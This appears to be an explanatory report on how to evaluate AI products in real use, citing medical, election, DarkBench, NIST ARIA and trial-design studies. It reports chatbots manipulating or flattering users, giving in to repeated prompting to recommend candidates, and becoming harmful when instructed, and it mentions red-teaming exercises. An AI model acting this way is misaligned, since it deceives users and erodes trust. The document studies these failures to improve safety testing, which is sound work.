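For a photo editor, a capability test would measure whether the model undresses people in photos on request. A human-interaction test would measure how many users ask it to, and a systemic study might look at whether girls at a school stop posting photos of themselves.

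Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, also reviewed the evaluations that they knew of up to October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and three-quarters dealt only with text. They found four evaluations of audio and none of video. Those counts are three years old, but the recent system cards still rely heavily on scoring outputs.

### When model scores mislead about products

Medical advice provides some of the best evidence that a good model score may not carry over to users. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten. They randomly assigned each person to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked. Participants had to name a relevant condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling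 an ambulance. The researchers also gave the same descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

In Bean and colleagues' study, people who used the models did no better than the control group on either task. Users often left out important details and didn't always adopt a correct suggestion. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict these failures, so a company can't assume that a model playing the user will reveal what real users would do.

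The participants were acting out scenarios, and all three models are now old. The experiment also compared models rather than interface designs, so it can't show which interface would have helped. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that question in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. They work at Google, and 802 American adults agreed to take part through the Google Health app.

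Some participants used a chatbot with minimal instructions, while others used an agent, built on the same model, that gathered information about their problem and helped them prepare questions for their doctor. The agent did better both in blinded ratings by clinicians and in patients' own reports, but the two measures were not significantly correlated. Experts reading transcripts would therefore have missed much of what patients thought of the product.

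Election information has produced a public dispute over what evaluators should test. Before the November 2026 American midterm elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven AI products. McQue (2026) reported the results for the public radio network NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% of answers had errors that could have misled a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about a third of the time.

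Anthropic replied that the testers had done some of the testing through its API, which software developers use to send requests directly to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The non-profit said it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar. That comparison was internal, so outsiders can't tell how many questions it covered or how close the results were.

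Both sides could be right. The instructions on claude.ai may greatly affect conversations about self-harm but have little effect on answers about a registration deadline. Evaluators have to check whether the API is a fair substitute for the product for each kind of harm.

A similar argument followed Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a 2024 project in which expert testers rated about half of the AI models' answers inaccurate. Meta objected to testing through the API, and the testers replied that outside developers build products on it. An API test is useful to those developers, but evaluators shouldn't report its result as a finding about a consumer product that works differently.

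Testing only through the API can also make a product look safer than it is. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a request that triggered Fable 5's safety filter got a refusal through the API, but in Anthropic's own apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. An evaluator who used only the API could record a refusal where an app user would have received an answer, and would have no way to tell whether that answer was safe.

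NPR also ran a small test. Five chatbots declined to recommend candidates when first asked. After two or three prompts, including a statement that the user was in a hurry, four of them supplied lists that matched the user's stated views. A test with one question per conversation would have recorded five refusals.

OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that only about 0.01% of American Claude conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. These are reasonable points about how often people ask, but they don't show that the refusals work. NPR's test, in turn, didn't show that voters often get past them. An evaluation of the product would need to measure both how often people ask and how often the refusals hold.

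Most of this evidence concerns mistakes and advice, not deliberate misuse. The closest experimental evidence on misuse comes from the die-roll studies, where the way people gave instructions to a program greatly changed how many asked it to lie.

### What existing tests can see

The easiest tests to run look for manipulative text. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts intended to draw out six kinds of behaviour and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. They sent each prompt once to each of 14 models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o judged all 9,240 replies.

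| Category | What the judges looked for | Average share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rewording it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to create a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
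| Sycophancy | Using even slight dishonesty to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The average across the six categories ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Companies have since replaced all of these models. The prompts were deliberately provocative, so the figures don't show how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use. The three judges were also among the models tested, and Gemini rated brand bias in its own family of models more leniently than the other two did.

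Results also depend on how a test defines sycophancy, so a company could pass one test and do badly on another. Sycophancy was the rarest category in DarkBench, but Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with the person who was wrong in 51% of the disputes they tested.

Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't systematically test the private system prompts of chatbot products. They also note that nagging might appear in apps that send notifications, where testing with a list of prompts can't detect it.

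Newer benchmarks cover other behaviour but still score text. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts to test whether models encourage companionship or maintain boundaries. HumaneBench (2025) tests models with their normal settings, with instructions to protect users' wellbeing, and with instructions to disregard it. Most models became harmful when told to disregard it. The comparison is useful because a company could put either kind of instruction in its product, but it can't show which instructions a company uses.

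Test accounts let researchers examine the finished product. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the American non-profit Common Sense Media tested Grok with accounts posing as teenagers. It examined the app, the website and Grok's account on X, including default settings and a "Kids Mode". It found problems that a tester with only API access would have missed: harmful material got through even with Kids Mode on, and users received notifications inviting them back to conversations.

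A few test accounts can show that a failure is possible, but not how many teenagers encounter it. Testers also deliberately look for failures, and a new account may receive different replies from one with months of companion chats. Test accounts are most useful for checking features that should work every time, such as an age setting, because even a single failure is informative.

Researchers need real participants to find out how a product affects people. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how using AI affected people's political knowledge instead of only checking the AI's answers. People who used a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet. A model can make mistakes and still leave its users better informed, so a human trial may be more reassuring than a count of false statements.

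Products can also perform differently on the same task. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with the company NewsGuard in which chatbots pushed back against false stories more reliably than AI summaries in search results did. The chatbots and summaries may have used different models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the interface. But it shows why a company shouldn't report a single score for all its AI products.

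### NIST's three kinds of testing

America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine several methods in a programme called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. One task was to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. The others were to plan meals that met the user's requirements and to give accurate travel advice.

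NIST tested applications in three ways. Model testing used a short list of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to break the application's rules and reported how many attacks they made, how many worked and how much effort they took. In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary purpose. Experts annotated the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. Each application did a different task, so the scores can be compared only within a row.

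| Task | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Field testing, shared questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

The TV application's risk score was nearly twice as high with ordinary users as in model testing, mostly because the field score also includes the users' own opinions and some extra questions for the experts. Most of the gap disappears in the last column, which averages only the five expert questions that NIST used in both tests.

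The meal planner's score still falls by more than half, from 6.30 to 2.84, while the travel application's almost triples. So the short list of prompts exaggerated the meal planner's risk and understated the travel application's. The list for meal planning had only eight prompts, including one that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users probably made easier requests. With so few prompts, a different list could have produced quite different scores.

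ARIA added people to the evaluation but left out most of the interface. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes a connection to each application that opens a session, sends text to get a response, and closes the session. Field testers used the applications inside NIST's own test environment, so they wouldn't have seen a company's own presets, edit buttons or notifications. NIST could test these features by giving testers the finished app and recording what they tapped as well as what they typed.

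### How an interface changes what the AI learns

Most of these tests also last only one session. Ibrahim and colleagues developed DECAI (Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems) to describe what happens when people use a product repeatedly. The model uses ideas from control theory, the study of systems that adjust in response to feedback.

A thermostat controls a heater, the heater warms the room, and a sensor reports the new temperature back to the thermostat. In DECAI, the AI corresponds to the thermostat and the user to the room. The interface acts as both heater and sensor because it presents the AI's output to the user and records the user's response. A design can therefore affect people directly and also distort what the system learns about them.

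One of their examples is TikTok's "not interested" button. At the time of the study, users could reach it only through a menu or by pressing and holding the screen. A teenager who sees a disturbing video and can't find the button may simply watch it. The system counts the viewing time as interest and recommends more videos like it.

Ibrahim and colleagues divide an assessment into five stages:

1. Describe the user's situation, including their skill, knowledge and emotional state.
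2. Identify the design features and how strongly each encourages or discourages an action, using Davis's six verbs.
3. Predict the effect on the user's behaviour and welfare.
4. Ask how that effect changes as the cycle repeats.
5. Find out how often the system collects data and updates itself.

If this is right, moving the hidden button into plain view would reduce repeated recommendations of harmful videos. A company could test this by moving the button for a random half of users and comparing the two groups after a month. A one-day test might miss the difference because the recommendations wouldn't have had time to change.

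DECAI generates hypotheses but doesn't estimate how large an effect will be. It also describes only one person using one AI system, so an evaluator applying it to image editing would have to add the victim and the audience. For example, if a faked picture attracts replies and the social network then shows it to more people, the attention rewards its maker and gives others an example to copy.

### A test for one new feature

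Suppose a company wants to replace the text box in its photo editor with an edit button under every picture. Each month, 1 in 1,000 users of the text box tries to make a harmful edit. The company wants to know whether the button would at least double that rate.

The evaluation should measure how often the product complies with harmful requests before any user gets the button. Testers would use the finished product in a closed environment, pressing each preset as well as typing requests. If they make 1,000 varied harmful requests and 5% succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3.7% to 6.5%. The live trial would produce only a few dozen attempts, too few for such a precise estimate.

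The company then gives the button to a small random group and keeps the text box for an equally large comparison group. The approximate number of users needed in each group is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

p₁ is the share of people who make an attempt with the text box, and p₂ is the share the company wants to detect with the button. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a rise from 0.001 to 0.002, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, which gives about 23,500 users in each group, or 47,000 in total.

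| Rise to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 per 1,000 users | About 1,100 users |
| From 1 to 2 per 1,000 users | About 23,500 users |
| From 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 users | About 78,000 users |
| From 2 to 4 per 100,000 conversations | About 1.2 million conversations |

The last row is close to a real case, in which Anthropic studied 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% broke its election rules. If that percentage applies to the whole sample, that is only about five conversations, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large. A chatbot company would need a very large trial to detect a doubling of something so rare.

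The calculation counts people who make at least one attempt. Counting every attempt would be less reliable, because a few persistent users could make most of the attempts. If each misuser made ten attempts, a rate of 1 attempt per 1,000 users would mean 1 misuser per 10,000, and the trial would need ten times as many people.

False alarms can also hide a doubling in the number of harmful users. Suppose a filter correctly flags every harmful user but also flags 5 innocent users per 1,000. The company would see a rise from 6 to 7 flagged users per 1,000 instead of a rise from 1 to 2. Staff should therefore review the flagged requests without knowing which group they came from. They also need to check a sample of unflagged requests, in case the button leads people to ask for things the filter doesn't recognise.

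Before the trial starts, the company should decide what would end the trial. It could withdraw the button immediately if anyone published a sexualised image of a real person made with it. It could also stop once 36 of the 23,500 people with the button had tried to misuse it. If the button has no effect on misuse, about 23 or 24 people are likely to try, and the number reaches 36 only about 1% of the time. If the button doubles misuse, the number reaches 36 about 95% of the time. The company can check the total every day without increasing the risk of a false alarm, because the total never goes down.

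To limit harm during the trial, the company should block every harmful request it detects and keep all new images private. It can still count the attempts, but the trial then measures how many people try once and provides less evidence about what they would do after seeing a request succeed. Keeping images private also stops people in the comparison group from seeing and copying them. If the company later wants to make images public by default, it has to run the trial again, because the first one never exposed anyone to other people's results.

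A passing result should therefore apply only to the version tested. The company would repeat the trial after changing a default, adding a preset or offering the button to a new group, such as teenagers. For a companion chatbot, the company could instead wait several months and then ask consenting users about their sleep and time with friends.

### Objections and replies

**Interfaces change too quickly.** A company may alter a product every week, so a month-long trial could be out of date by the time it ends. The model's standing instructions also change, and *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) identifies a new rule against telling people that self-harm works or helps them.

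This is a good argument against a full trial for every change. A company could reserve trials for changes that put a risky function in front of more people, remove a step, or make results more public. For smaller changes, it could monitor the number of misusers per 1,000 users and investigate a sudden rise. Companies that already run A/B tests to measure return visits could use the same tools for this, though they would have to pay people to review harmful requests.

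**Outside developers build their own interfaces.** A model's maker can't test thousands of products that other companies build through its API. It could still publish results for the model alone and for its own app, which would show developers how much of the safety comes from the surrounding product. Each company would then test the features it designs. A two-person business can't recruit 47,000 users, but it can check its presets and defaults by hand, and its product will rarely reach as many people as a social network does. Nudification sites have no interest in safety testing, so testing can't replace enforcement against them.

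**Tests on users can hurt people.** That harm is the most serious ethical problem when the likely victim isn't a user. Someone who joins a trial can consent to see a new button, but can't consent on behalf of a classmate whose photo they edit. Blocking harmful results reduces the risk, but filters miss some of them. Before testing on users, a company should measure how often the model complies with harmful requests, and abandon the feature if it complies too often.

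The alternative to a small trial is often to release the feature to everyone, which exposes more people and leaves no comparison group. This is a reason to run the trial only if the company would otherwise launch the feature. If the company already has good reason to think a feature is dangerous, such as a preset that undresses people, it shouldn't need a trial to justify leaving it out.

Full disclosure is also a problem, because people who know that researchers are counting harmful requests will probably make fewer of them. The company could tell users that it tests new features and analyses requests for safety, without saying exactly what it measures. An independent ethics board should decide whether that is enough disclosure and exclude children from any trial that might expose them to harm.

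**Evaluating interfaces takes resources from work on severe risks.** OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, it can attack many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. If a single successful attack could cause a disaster, evaluators need to know whether the model can carry one out, and a count of attempts per 1,000 users is much less useful. A government institute with a few dozen specialists might reasonably study the model's capabilities first.

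The conflict is smaller inside a large company, where product analysts and user researchers can run a trial of an edit button while security specialists test cyberattacks. The two kinds of testing also need different evidence. Counting attempts works well for common harms such as faked nudes, because halving the attempts would spare many people even though some still succeed.

### Who could run and publish the tests

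Only the company can give a feature to a random group of its users and see all the requests that follow. Because the company has a commercial interest in a good result, an outside auditor could agree with it beforehand on what to measure and when to end the test, then check the counts. Large platforms in the EU could include the results in the risk assessments they already have to produce.

The published report should give the number of people in each group, which version they used, how many made an attempt and how many attempts succeeded. It doesn't need to include anyone's conversations or the wording of successful attacks. It should also say whether testers used the API or the product, which would prevent some arguments like the one over Claude's election answers.

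Public institutes and non-profits can recruit volunteers, compare products and use test accounts to check whether safety settings work, all without a company's permission. They can't measure how a button changes behaviour across a whole platform, but they can identify features that deserve a proper trial.

Publicly funded evaluations can go unpublished. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems in a two-day red-teaming exercise connected with ARIA, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The results were reportedly not published for political reasons. An institute that tests interfaces would do better to register its plan publicly and commit to a publication date before it knows whether the results will embarrass anyone.
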